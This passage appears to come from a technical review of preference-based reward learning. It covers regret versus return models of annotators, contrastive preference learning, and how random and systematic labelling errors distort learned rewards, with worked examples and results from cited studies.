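With no estimation error, the mistake leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues prove this by considering any reward function whose highest value in every state is exactly 0:

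1. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a return above 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0, so an agent that always picks such an action has a return of 0. The optimal value V is therefore 0 in every state.
3. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a).
4. The best actions are therefore the ones with the highest immediate reward.

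The optimal advantage satisfies the condition because, by definition, it is 0 for the best actions in each state and negative for all others. Used as a reward, it gives exactly the same optimal actions as the ground-truth reward.

The discount factor drops out in step 3, so the learner can use any value of γ. If annotators judge by return instead, γ cannot be inferred from one-step comparisons, and a wrong guess can reverse which decision is best. If the learner happens to use the annotators' own γ, the advantage ranks all policies correctly, not just the optimal ones, because the expected discounted sum of a policy's advantages equals its expected return minus that of an optimal policy.

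It also makes learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced potential shaping, recommended the optimal value V as a potential. Averaged over an action's possible results, the shaped reward is then

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a),

which is the optimal advantage. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long corridor has to find the door by chance before it learns anything. With the advantage as its reward, it finds out after each step whether that step was a mistake.

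Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 grid tasks with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) by trial and error. They first estimated the advantage in each task from 100,000 noiseless regret labels. Q-learning needed less experience with the estimated advantage than with the ground-truth reward, and less still with the exact advantage.

But an agent with the advantage doesn't need trial and error, because it can choose the action with the highest advantage in each state. In the published version of the paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) report that choosing actions this way outperformed Q-learning with any of the three rewards.

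### When the best action does not score zero

A learner with limited data can only estimate the advantage, and the highest estimate in a state may not be 0. Comparisons of equally long segments also leave a constant undetermined, so all the estimates may be too high or too low by the same amount. This constant doesn't affect a learner that directly chooses the action with the highest score, because it shifts every action's score equally. But it can affect planning, in which a computer treats the scores as rewards and searches for the policy with the highest return.

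In the corridor, suppose the learner adds a constant c to every advantage. A step away from the door and a step back then score 2c − 2 in total. If c is 0.5, this loop loses 1 point each time, and planning still leads the agent to the door. If c is 1.5, the loop gains 1 point each time. Without discounting, the agent can collect an unlimited total by walking back and forth, so it never leaves. Direct choice takes the agent to the door in both cases.

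The error can also make an agent leave when it should stay. Suppose the best policy is to continue forever, but the learner assigns each good step a reward of −0.1 instead of 0. The total reward for continuing then falls without limit, while the total for leaving is finite, so an agent that plans with the learned reward leaves.

The planned policy therefore never ends the episode if the best loop in the task has a positive total score, and always ends it if the total is negative. Whether this hurts depends on the task, and it can even help when the estimate has other errors. For example, the learner may score the wrong action highest in two neighbouring cells, so that direct choice moves the agent between them forever. Planning gets the agent out if that loop has a negative total score.

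Knox and colleagues tested this prediction on 90 grids of 3 to 10 cells. In 60 of them the best policy ended the episode, and in the other 30 it continued forever. They fitted an advantage to 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, using segments of one or two steps and noisy or noiseless labels, for a total of 1,080 runs. Planning and direct choice performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those differences were in the predicted direction. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal.

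The result supports the explanation but does not independently confirm it, because the researchers formed the hypothesis by analysing 90 small grids, apparently the same ones that produced the result. They also had to fit the scores before they could find the best loop, and they do not know what makes that loop's total positive or negative. A designer therefore cannot predict which way the bias will go.

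In both versions, the paper's table presenting the hypothesis also has all four entries reversed. For example, it lists planning as the better method when the best loop gains points and the best policy ends the episode. By the paper's own reasoning, planning would then never end the episode, so direct choice should do better.

### Adding steps after the end

One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, which makes the maximum exactly 0. When the researchers did this in 90 small grids, planning and direct choice performed identically. They advise against it, however, because it is justified only if the designer is confident that annotators judged by regret, and in that case direct choice is simpler.

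Knox and colleagues prefer to change the data. In many datasets, a segment has to fit entirely within an episode. They instead let a segment continue after the episode ends, in an absorbing state that the agent can never leave and where every step has a reward of 0. Suppose one three-step segment goes through the door and then stays in the absorbing state for two steps, while another takes three steps towards a more distant door. Both have zero regret, so the annotator has no preference. If the learner has added a constant c = 1.5 to every ordinary step, the segments score 1.5 and 4.5, and the learner predicts that the annotator will choose the first only 5% of the time. Its predictions match her answers only if c = 0.

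The researchers tested this remedy on 30 grids, using random three-step segments. In one condition the data included steps after the end of an episode, and in the other they replaced any segment that ended early. Including those steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, especially in larger datasets, but not all of them reached 0.

The paper contradicts itself about which method benefited. The main figure's caption reports a significant improvement for direct choice at every dataset size above 300 comparisons and almost no change for planning, but the text reports a large effect on planning and no noticeable effect on direct choice. The published version repeats both statements.

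The text is very probably right, and the caption seems to have swapped the names of the two methods. The table of predictions may contain the same error. Adding the same constant to every action's score cannot change which action scores highest, so removing it should help direct choice little. An appendix to the preprint describes poor performance from planning without the extra steps, and a 2024 poster by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommends adding them because planning can otherwise be "catastrophically poor".

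Even with the extra steps, planning did worse than direct choice, though not catastrophically. Knox and colleagues warn that the fitted scores still often contain an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode. Their results help explain why learners that assume return often succeed, but do not show that the assumption is safe.

### The regret reading of language-model fine-tuning

Developers of conversational systems such as InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 trained a reward model on people's comparisons of single responses, then trained the language model to produce responses with high scores. Knox and colleagues point out that this procedure is odd if the scores are rewards, because a conversation has several turns and a response should also get credit for what it makes possible later. Choosing each response by its immediate reward amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0,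 and the developers gave no reason for that choice.

If the scores are optimal advantages, the procedure makes sense. The advantage already includes the consequences for later turns, so the response with the highest score is the best choice whatever the value of γ. The fitting and the choice of response are the same under both readings, and only the interpretation differs. (An action here is a whole response. How the language model finds a high-scoring response word by word is a separate problem.)

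Suppose a user asks a vague question. If the assistant guesses what the user meant, it gets a reward of 2 and the conversation ends. If it asks for clarification, it gets nothing now and 5 on the next turn, which is worth 4.5 with γ = 0.9. The advantage is 0 for asking and −2.5 for guessing. An annotator who judges by regret prefers asking 92% of the time, while one who judges by return prefers guessing 88% of the time. The same training code produces an assistant that asks in the first case and one that guesses in the second.

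The equivalence is algebraic and does not depend on how people judge. The claim that annotators for language models do judge by regret is empirical. Knox calls it a hypothesis in his talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023), and the poster phrases it as a question. The direct human evidence that he and his colleagues cite comes from their 2022 paper, in which people compared segments of behaviour in a grid world, a very different task from comparing written answers.

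When a conversation ends after one response, the regret and return models give the same choice probabilities, so successful fine-tuning on single questions is consistent with both. Comparisons involving responses that help immediately but make later turns worse would better distinguish the two models.

The two readings lead to different algorithms when a segment contains several responses. With γ = 0, the return model counts only the first response, as Knox notes, while the regret model sums the advantages of all of them.

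### The reverse mistake

If annotators judge by return and the learner assumes regret, the consequences can be worse. Any optimal advantage function can be used as a reward function, but a reward function can be an optimal advantage function only if the highest reward available in every state is 0, and most reward functions do not meet that condition.

The simplest failure is short-sightedness. A learner that treats immediate rewards as advantages picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so the assistant in the example above guesses. In the corridor, an annotator who compares single steps by return has no preference among them. A learner that assumes regret therefore rates all actions as equally good, and its agent moves at random.

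Subtracting the highest score in each state can also do harm. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes to a door in the starting cell and has only one available action in every later cell. One route has two steps, with rewards of −1 and −10, and the other has three steps, with rewards of −1 each. The totals are −11 and −3, so the longer route is better. After the subtraction, every step has a reward of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either route. Knox and colleagues cite this danger as a reason not to subtract, although they do not test it.

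The preprint describes the return assumption as attractive because it can perform well whichever way annotators judge. The published version is more cautious and adds that the assumption introduces an arbitrary bias toward or against ending the episode. The choice of assumption therefore depends on the task as well as on the annotators. If every episode has the same length, the bias has little effect and assuming return is safer.

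### Learning a policy without a reward

A designer who is confident that annotators judge by regret can fit a policy directly to the comparisons, without learning a reward function, using the method derived in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023).

They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. It maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) − α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy π* is then random, and it has a simple relation to the optimal advantage:

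A(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

The learner can therefore replace each advantage in the regret model with α times the action's log probability, log π(a|s). A segment's score becomes the discounted sum of these terms over its steps, and the learner adjusts the policy until the scores predict the labels. Suppose α is 1 and the optimal policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their advantages are −0.11 and −2.30, and an annotator comparing the two actions prefers the first with probability 0.9.

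This substitution also fixes the constant, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, and adding 0.5 to each log-probability would multiply them all by 1.65. The learner has no planning step in which a loop could accumulate points, and it does not need the library of policies that Knox and colleagues used to estimate regret in 2022.

Hejna and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be recovered exactly from unlimited regret labels. If the fitted policy matches every choice probability, it also gives the correct difference between any two segments' scores. The proof converts the scores from logarithms back to probabilities and adds up the equations for segments that differ only in their last action. The probabilities of the possible last actions sum to 1 under both the fitted and the optimal policy, so the last step drops out of the equations. Repeating this shortens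 the segments until the equations give the probability of each single action.

The annotators in the proof judge by a slightly different kind of regret. In a state with two equally good actions, the optimal policy takes each half the time, so with α = 1 both have an advantage of −0.69. In a state with only one good action, that action has an advantage close to 0. Under the model, an annotator comparing a good action from each state therefore has a 0.67 probability of preferring the one from the state with only one good action. Under ordinary regret, she would be indifferent. This difference shrinks as α gets smaller.

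With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the compared segments. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, raising both segments' original scores by 1 increases the gap between the preferred score and the scaled rejected score by 0.5. This reduces the loss, so training favours policies that stay close to the behaviour in the data.

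They tested the method on six simulated robot arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a drawer. The segments had 64 steps and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. To label the segments by regret, they trained a separate policy that always succeeded and used its value estimates. One of the methods they compared, P-IQL, fits a reward by assuming that preferences reflect return, then trains a policy on that reward. This assumption is wrong when the labels reflect regret, which is the mismatch that Knox and colleagues analysed.

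Contrastive preference learning did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received the robot's state as input and the data had one comparison for every two segments. With image inputs and the same amount of labelling, it did about as well as the earlier methods on most tasks. When every possible pair was labelled, it did better on four tasks and tied on one. It also had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

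The regret labels match the method's own assumption, so these results show that it is efficient when annotators judge by regret, but not how it performs when they judge in some other way. A small test with human labels used 100 comparisons for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. The table gives the average scores for two simulated walking and hopping robots, where higher is better. The Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward before training a policy.

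| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The contrastive method was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for the walker's replay data did not follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The test also had so few labels that the researchers trained a model to predict the human choices and used its predictions to label many more pairs.

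Hejna and colleagues also show that Direct Preference Optimization is a special case of their method in which segments are one step long and start in the same state. Later work has built on the method, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, a 2025 paper on learning safe behaviour from existing data, which starts from the contrastive loss.

### Who acts after the clip?

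The optimal advantage measures an action's value assuming the agent will behave optimally from then on, but the agents in the clips usually do not. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that contrastive preference learning treats all behaviour as though an optimal policy had produced it. The paper instead defines regret as the expected return of the optimal policy minus the return achieved by the policy that produced the behaviour.

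Write Qπ(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a and then continues with its actual policy π. The new regret of an action has two parts:

V(s) − Qπ(s, a) = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + [Q(s, a) − Qπ(s, a)].

The first bracket is the ordinary regret of the action. The second is the return lost to the agent's later mistakes. Suppose an agent two cells from a door steps towards it. The step's ordinary regret is 0. If the agent is clumsy and needs five steps on average to cover the last cell, its expected return is −6 instead of −2, and the new regret is 4. For a competent agent, the new regret of the same step is 0.

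In the maximum-entropy version, the second bracket becomes a sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences between the agent's policy and the optimal policy in the states the agent is likely to visit. To calculate this sum, the learner has to know which policy produced each segment, hence the name "policy-labeled". This is easy when a developer's own agents generated the segments, and harder when they come from elsewhere.

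Whether the correction helps depends on what annotators imagine will happen next. An annotator who has watched a clumsy robot may expect it to stay clumsy and so rate its clip lower. If she judges only the decisions in the clip, or does not know which agent she is watching, the ordinary regret model describes her better and the correction introduces an error.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to text. Training usually penalizes a language model for moving away from a reference model, so the paper replaces log π* with log(π*/π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model's probability. A step that the optimal policy takes 60% of the time scores 0.69 if the reference model takes it 30% of the time, and 0 if the reference model takes it equally often.

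According to the 2026 paper, the main argument for policy labels was that when outcomes depend partly on chance, a learner may confuse the effects of a poor policy with those of bad luck. That argument does not apply to text, where the chosen words fully determine the next state. The paper instead argues for regret in language models based on how people judge unfinished work. If only the final answer of a mathematical solution earns a reward, a sound intermediate step and a mistaken one have the same partial return, so an annotator has a reason to prefer the sound step only under a measure that accounts for future reward.

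## How much random labelling error can reward learning tolerate?

In most of the tests so far, the labels either contained no mistakes or contained exactly the randomness that the preference model assumes. Real records also contain other errors, such as when an annotator misreads a question or clicks the wrong button, or a program stores two answers in the wrong order. Under logistic choice, reversals become rarer as the reward gap grows, but a misclick is equally likely whatever the size of the gap.

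### How random flips compress the reward

Suppose an annotator prefers the first segment with probability p, and an unrelated error then flips each answer with probability e. The record favours the first segment if she preferred it and no flip occurred, or if she preferred the second and a flip did occur:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

It follows that p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below 50%, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, so the segment that people choose more often still wins more often in the records. Enough labels on a pair will therefore show which segment that is. If e is 50%, each segment wins half the time in the records, whatever people choose. If e is above 50%, the segment that people choose less often wins more often.

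Random flips distort the sizes of the reward gaps. A learner that ignores the flips takes the log-odds of p′ as the gap. With 20% flips, a true gap of 2 gives a recorded rate of 72.8% and a fitted gap of 0.99, while a true gap of 4 gives 78.9% and 1.32. The recorded rate can never exceed 80%, so the fitted gap can never exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Flips shrink small gaps to about 60% of their true size and shrink large gaps much more, so the distortion is not just a harmless change of scale.

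Ignoring randomly flipped labels can change an agent's decision. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields +2 with probability 0.6 and −4 otherwise. The risky action averages −0.4, so the agent should play safe. If annotators compare each outcome only with the safe one, and 20% of their labels are flipped, a learner that ignores the flips values the outcomes at +0.99 and −1.32. The risky action then seems to average +0.06, so the agent takes it. In this example, any flip rate above about 7.5% changes the choice, even with unlimited labels. Picking the best of several finished answers depends only on their order, so it can tolerate a much higher flip rate.

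### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the probability e that a label is flipped is known, the preference model can account for the flips by computing the usual preference probability P and fitting (1 − 2e)P + e to the recorded labels. Christiano and colleagues do this when they assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer is wrong half the time, so e = 5%.

Another method changes the loss. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the true answer is "first", and ℓ₂ the loss if it is "second". The learner needs a corrected loss for each recorded answer, c₁ and c₂, whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the true answer:

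(1 − e)c₁ + e c₂ = ℓ₁ and e c₁ + (1 − e)c₂ = ℓ₂.

Solving the two equations gives

c₁ = [(1 − e)ℓ₁ − eℓ₂] / (1 − 2e),

and c₂ is the same with ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ exchanged. With 20% flips, c₁ is 1.33ℓ₁ − 0.33ℓ₂, so each label counts for more than one vote in favour of the recorded answer and a third of a vote against the other. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, derive the general version for labels that mark single responses as good or bad, where the chance of recording a good response as bad may differ from the reverse. Their correction works if the two rates add up to less than 1.

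The correction removes the bias but does not restore the information lost to the flips. For a nearly tied pair, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same precision, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. For a pair with a gap of 4, 20% flips raise the number about 26-fold, because the learner can't easily distinguish the flips from the rare real reversals that would show the gap's size. The corrected loss on a single label also has no lower limit, so a network flexible enough to fit every label separately can keep reducing it by making the gaps larger.

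The learner's assumed flip rate has to be accurate. The table shows what a learner with unlimited labels infers in the risky task when the true flip rate is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted win | Fitted loss | Fitted average of risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | −1.32 | +0.06 |
| 10% | 1.30 | −1.83 | +0.05 |
| 15% | 1.56 | −2.35 | −0.005 |
| 20% | 2.00 | −4.00 | −0.40 |
| 21% | 2.13 | −6.60 | −1.36 |

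Assuming half the true flip rate still leads to the wrong action. Assuming a rate one percentage point too high inflates the loss by 65%. If the assumed flip rate is 22%, no finite reward fits, because the recorded preference rate of 78.9% exceeds the 78% maximum that this flip rate allows.

### Why the flip rate is hard to estimate

Researchers can estimate a constant flip rate from a chain of comparisons. Suppose annotators compare clips A, B and C, and are recorded as choosing A over B and B over C 72.8% of the time each. Under logistic choice, A should beat C in 87.8% of the records if there are no flips, 84.5% if the flip rate is 10%, and 78.9% if it is 20%. The estimate depends on the logistic assumption, because annotators who make no labelling errors could produce the same rates for all three pairs if their choices follow a curve that levels off early.

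If labels are flipped at a constant rate, the learner doesn't have to decide between these explanations. The flips only change the curve that relates reward differences to choice probabilities, so a method that estimates this curve from the data, like those Kallus tested, can in principle account for them.

The problem is harder when the flip rate varies from pair to pair. If one answer wins 70% of the recorded comparisons, annotators may truly prefer it 70% of the time with no flips, or 90% of the time with a flip rate of 25%. Pan and colleagues note that one generally cannot identify a separate flip rate for each example from noisy labels alone.

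Errors that concentrate on close pairs can make a uniform correction worse than none. Suppose half the pairs have a reward gap of 1 and a flip rate of 40%, and the other half have a gap of 4 and no flips. Without a correction, the learner fits gaps of 0.19 and 4. If it corrects every label for the average flip rate of 20%, the small gap rises only to 0.31, and the large one has no finite estimate because the better response wins 98% of the recorded comparisons, while a 20% flip rate would allow at most 80%. The corrected reward therefore exaggerates the difference between the two gaps more than the uncorrected one does.

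Difficulty can also depend on something other than the reward gap. Suppose two pairs of answers both have a gap of 2, but one pair is technical and its labels have an additional 40% flip rate. The learner fits a gap of 2 for the easy pair and 0.31 for the technical one, so it greatly underestimates how much quality matters in technical answers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, examines noise that depends on features of the behaviour.

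Pan and colleagues use a small set of verified labels to estimate the varying rates. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network predicts two flip rates for each response, one for each direction of error.
2. The method uses these rates to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one.
3. It matches the converted labels to verified labels on responses with similar content, and adjusts the predicted rates to reduce the mismatch.
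4. It trains the reward model with the corrected loss.

For the test, they turned the ratings in three public datasets into "good" and "bad" labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean, and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied with the response. The table shows the R² of the reward models' predictions on clean test labels. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label.

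| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Corrected loss, separate rates | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Correcting for a single error rate achieved between a quarter and just over half of the improvement from using separate rates. The experiment built in the variation in error rates, so it shows how much a single-rate correction can miss, but not how much error rates vary among real annotators.

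Pan and colleagues also trained language models on rewards learned from the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF labels. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.794 when the correction used separate flip rates and 0.665 without a correction. LLaMA3.1-8B's scores were 0.696 and 0.522. The correction improved the policies as well as the predictions, though collecting verified labels may be expensive in some fields.

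### Simulated teachers

Researchers in robotics and simulated control studied mistaken labels earlier. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around a program that imitates an imperfect annotator, or "teacher". The program separates choice randomness from mistakes. For each pair of segments it does the following:

1. If neither segment reaches a minimum return, it skips the pair.
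2. If the two returns are very close, it labels the segments as equally good.
3. Otherwise, it chooses between them by logistic choice, with an adjustable amount of randomness.
4. It then flips the answer with a fixed probability.

The program can also discount the earlier steps of a segment, to imitate someone who mainly remembers the end. Lee and colleagues compared a teacher that always picked the higher return with five others, each with one imperfection. The "Mistake" teacher flipped 10% of otherwise perfect answers. The "Stoc" teacher followed logistic choice and made no additional mistakes.

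The study tested two learning algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. Both algorithms learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. The Stoc result cannot come from a wrong choice curve, because the Stoc teacher's choices follow the logistic curve that both algorithms assumed. When data are limited, random choices leave fewer informative labels, even if the model allows for the randomness.

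The Mistake teacher picks the better segment 90% of the time, regardless of the reward gap between the two segments, so its error rate contains no information about the size of that gap. A learner that assumed logistic choice and saw each pair many times would estimate a gap of 2.2 for every pair.

On the four-legged walking task, agents sometimes did better with teachers that skipped pairs or marked them as equal than with one that always gave the correct order. This is probably because labelling one of two nearly identical segments as better pushes their fitted rewards apart, while labelling them "equal" pulls the rewards together.

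Later work reused these teachers. In *RIME* (2024), the threshold for an "equal" label depends on the agent's current average return, so the teacher treats larger differences as ties once the agent has improved. These benchmarks measure a trained agent's return, which reflects how reward errors affect its behaviour. Many later studies of language reward models evaluate only the reward model's predictions.

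### Random swaps in language data

Researchers usually test tolerance for random labelling error on language data by picking a fixed share of pairs at random and swapping their "chosen" and "rejected" labels, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) did this to the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot responses. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

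Moderate label noise barely reduced accuracy. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. Yet the model trained with 10% swapped ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. Accuracy changed little because the newly correct rankings mostly offset the newly incorrect ones.

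Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a quarter of them are wrong, independently of the model's own errors, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. The real difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 5.

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Under the compression formula, the smallest gaps halve when 25% of labels are swapped, and larger gaps halve sooner. The smaller model's result fits this, but the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than the formula allows with unlimited data, possibly because one pass through the data did not bring that model to the best fit.

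Wu then tested how well the reward models selected answers. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took the response each reward model scored highest, then rescored it with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels had been swapped, the less the selected responses improved on a random pick, and at 50% there was no improvement. The noisy reward models' own scores for their selected responses still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who monitored only those scores would see apparent progress. The original human labels were also imperfect, so the experiment measures departure from the model trained on them, not from the annotators' true preferences.

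Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, but doing the same to the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Reversing every label in a group is a harsher test than ordinary uncertainty, because an annotator who cannot decide between two close answers is more likely to pick at random than to choose the worse one every time.

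*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated flipped labels, with the probability of a flip depending on features of the example, and tested methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The accuracy of Direct Preference Optimization fell sharply as flips became more common, while losses designed for noisy labels were moderately robust. A method that also learned a flip probability for each example did best, and its estimates closely matched the simulated probabilities. It succeeded partly because the errors followed a pattern that its features could represent.

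### Graded labels and discarded examples

Graded labels can be wrong without reversing a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method, which learns the thresholds between grades, by moving labels on a seven-level scale (−3 to +3) up or down by one level. The average score on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, was 0.843 before the change and between 0.808 and 0.846 after it, even when every label was moved. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into a preference for the other answer, so this is a mild test when the benchmark measures only which answer ranks higher.

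In the other test, they replaced labels with a random level. If the original label preferred one answer, only three of the seven levels favour the other, so the share of reversed preferences is much smaller than the share of replaced labels. The second column below is calculated from this. RM-Bench is another set of answer pairs.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
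|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Afsharrad and colleagues correctly report that meaningful learning continues when they replace half the labels, but this is closer to tolerating 21% flips than 50%. Small differences between rows may be due to chance, since moving every label by one level gave a slightly higher RewardBench score than using the original labels. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these rewards.

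A learner can discard suspicious labels instead of correcting all of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SelectiveRM. Optimal transport matches two collections of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here it matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions, and the mismatch is large if the responses differ in content or the label differs from the prediction. The method leaves the part with the largest mismatch unmatched, so a "bad" label on a response that closely resembles many good ones has little or no influence on training.

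With 20% of labels flipped in each direction, SelectiveRM achieved an R² of 0.308 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.087 for ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM achieved 0.772 and ordinary training 0.642. Reducing the flips to 5% raised SelectiveRM's R² only to 0.376 on HelpSteer and 0.791 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The flip rates in these tests depended only on whether the true label was good or bad, although the researchers justify the method by arguing that error rates vary with the response.

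Training language models on the rewards produced smaller gains. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench rose from 0.727 with ordinary training to 0.745 with SelectiveRM, and LLaMA2-7B's rose from 0.953 to 0.965. Another language model judged the responses, and training lasted only 20 steps.

SelectiveRM needs no verified labels, but it has to estimate how much data to discard. It also assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores, so it can discard correct labels on unusual responses and keep labels that are consistently biased. In the CleanRM test with varying flip rates, SelectiveRM achieved an R² of 0.286 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.343 for the method that uses verified labels.

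### Why the reported tolerances differ

The percentages in these studies count different kinds of error. A 30% error rate can mean that a program reversed 30% of pairs at random, reversed the closest 30%, or replaced 30% of graded labels, which reverses only about 13% of preferences. Random reversals leave most labels correct for every kind of pair, while reversing all the close pairs makes most labels wrong for those pairs only.

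The amount of error reward learning can tolerate depends as much on how success is measured. Wu cites a 2024 finding by Shen, Sharma and Qin that reward models seem robust to random label flips below 30–40%. His own accuracy results are compatible with this, but the smaller model's average score gap had already halved at 16%. In the risky task above, flipping 7.5% of labels changes the best action without changing the order of any two outcomes, so an experiment that measures only order cannot detect the failure.

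The amount of data also affects the result, because random errors average out across many similar pairs. A model trained on 160,800 comparisons can tolerate a flip rate that would ruin one trained on a few hundred. Researchers also add artificial flips to datasets that already contain different, unknown amounts of error, so flipping 10% of the labels does not produce a total error rate of 10%.

### Estimated noise and verified errors

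The amount of error in public datasets is uncertain. In the SelectiveRM paper, Pan and colleagues checked five of them with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
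| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. A model's prediction may differ from a label because the annotator made a mistake, because the pair was close, or because the model is poor. The HH-RLHF scan also seems to have treated each response separately as good or bad, since it covered 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs. A chosen response may be bad and still better than the rejected one, so a prediction made from one response alone can conflict with a correct comparison.

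Disagreement between people is also weak evidence of error. Wu reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and that 50 participants in his own experiment agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Two people will agree on 63% of pairs if each pair has a correct answer and each person independently chooses the wrong one 24.5% of the time. They will also agree on 63% if neither makes errors and both follow logistic choice with a reward gap of 1.1. People who want different things can agree at the same rate without making any errors.

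According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback was so widespread that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data months after its release. An automatic scan can miss this kind of error because a model trained on consistently wrong scores may learn to reproduce them.

Asking annotators to review their own answers may not expose errors either. Wu's participants chose between two responses. On some trials, the page then showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they had to justify the choice. They failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. The page showed only that one response, so participants could not compare the two again. A review that shows both responses might catch more errors, but Wu did not test one.

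## When do systematic errors in judgement lead to the wrong reward?

Random errors average out over many labels, at least for the order of two segments, but errors that all point the same way do not. Suppose an annotator means to judge answers by quality alone but unintentionally adds 0.5 to the score for every 100 extra words. If one answer is better than another by 1 but 300 words shorter, she scores it 0.5 lower than the other and prefers it only 38% of the time. An unbiased annotator would prefer it 73% of the time.

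Her choices follow the logistic model exactly, with quality plus length as the reward. More data therefore lets a learner recover quality plus length more precisely. The learner predicts her answers to new pairs as well as any model could, so accuracy on held-out pairs does not reveal the error. The error does harm when an agent optimises the learned reward. Suppose quality peaks at 300 words and falls by 0.1 times the square of the distance from that peak, measured in hundreds of words. The learned reward then peaks at 550 words, where quality is about 0.6 below its best.

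Some systematic errors are harmless, because an error matters only if it changes something that the reward is used to compute. Suppose an annotator watches a robot in an undiscounted task that ends only at the goal, and gives extra credit to clips that end nearer the goal than they began. The learner attributes this credit to the individual steps, which amounts to potential shaping and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

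### A small error in the human model, a large error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one negative and one positive theorem about whether a nearly correct model of people gives a nearly correct reward. Both concern rewards inferred from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner assumes a human model, which gives the probability of each action for any reward, and chooses the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most likely.
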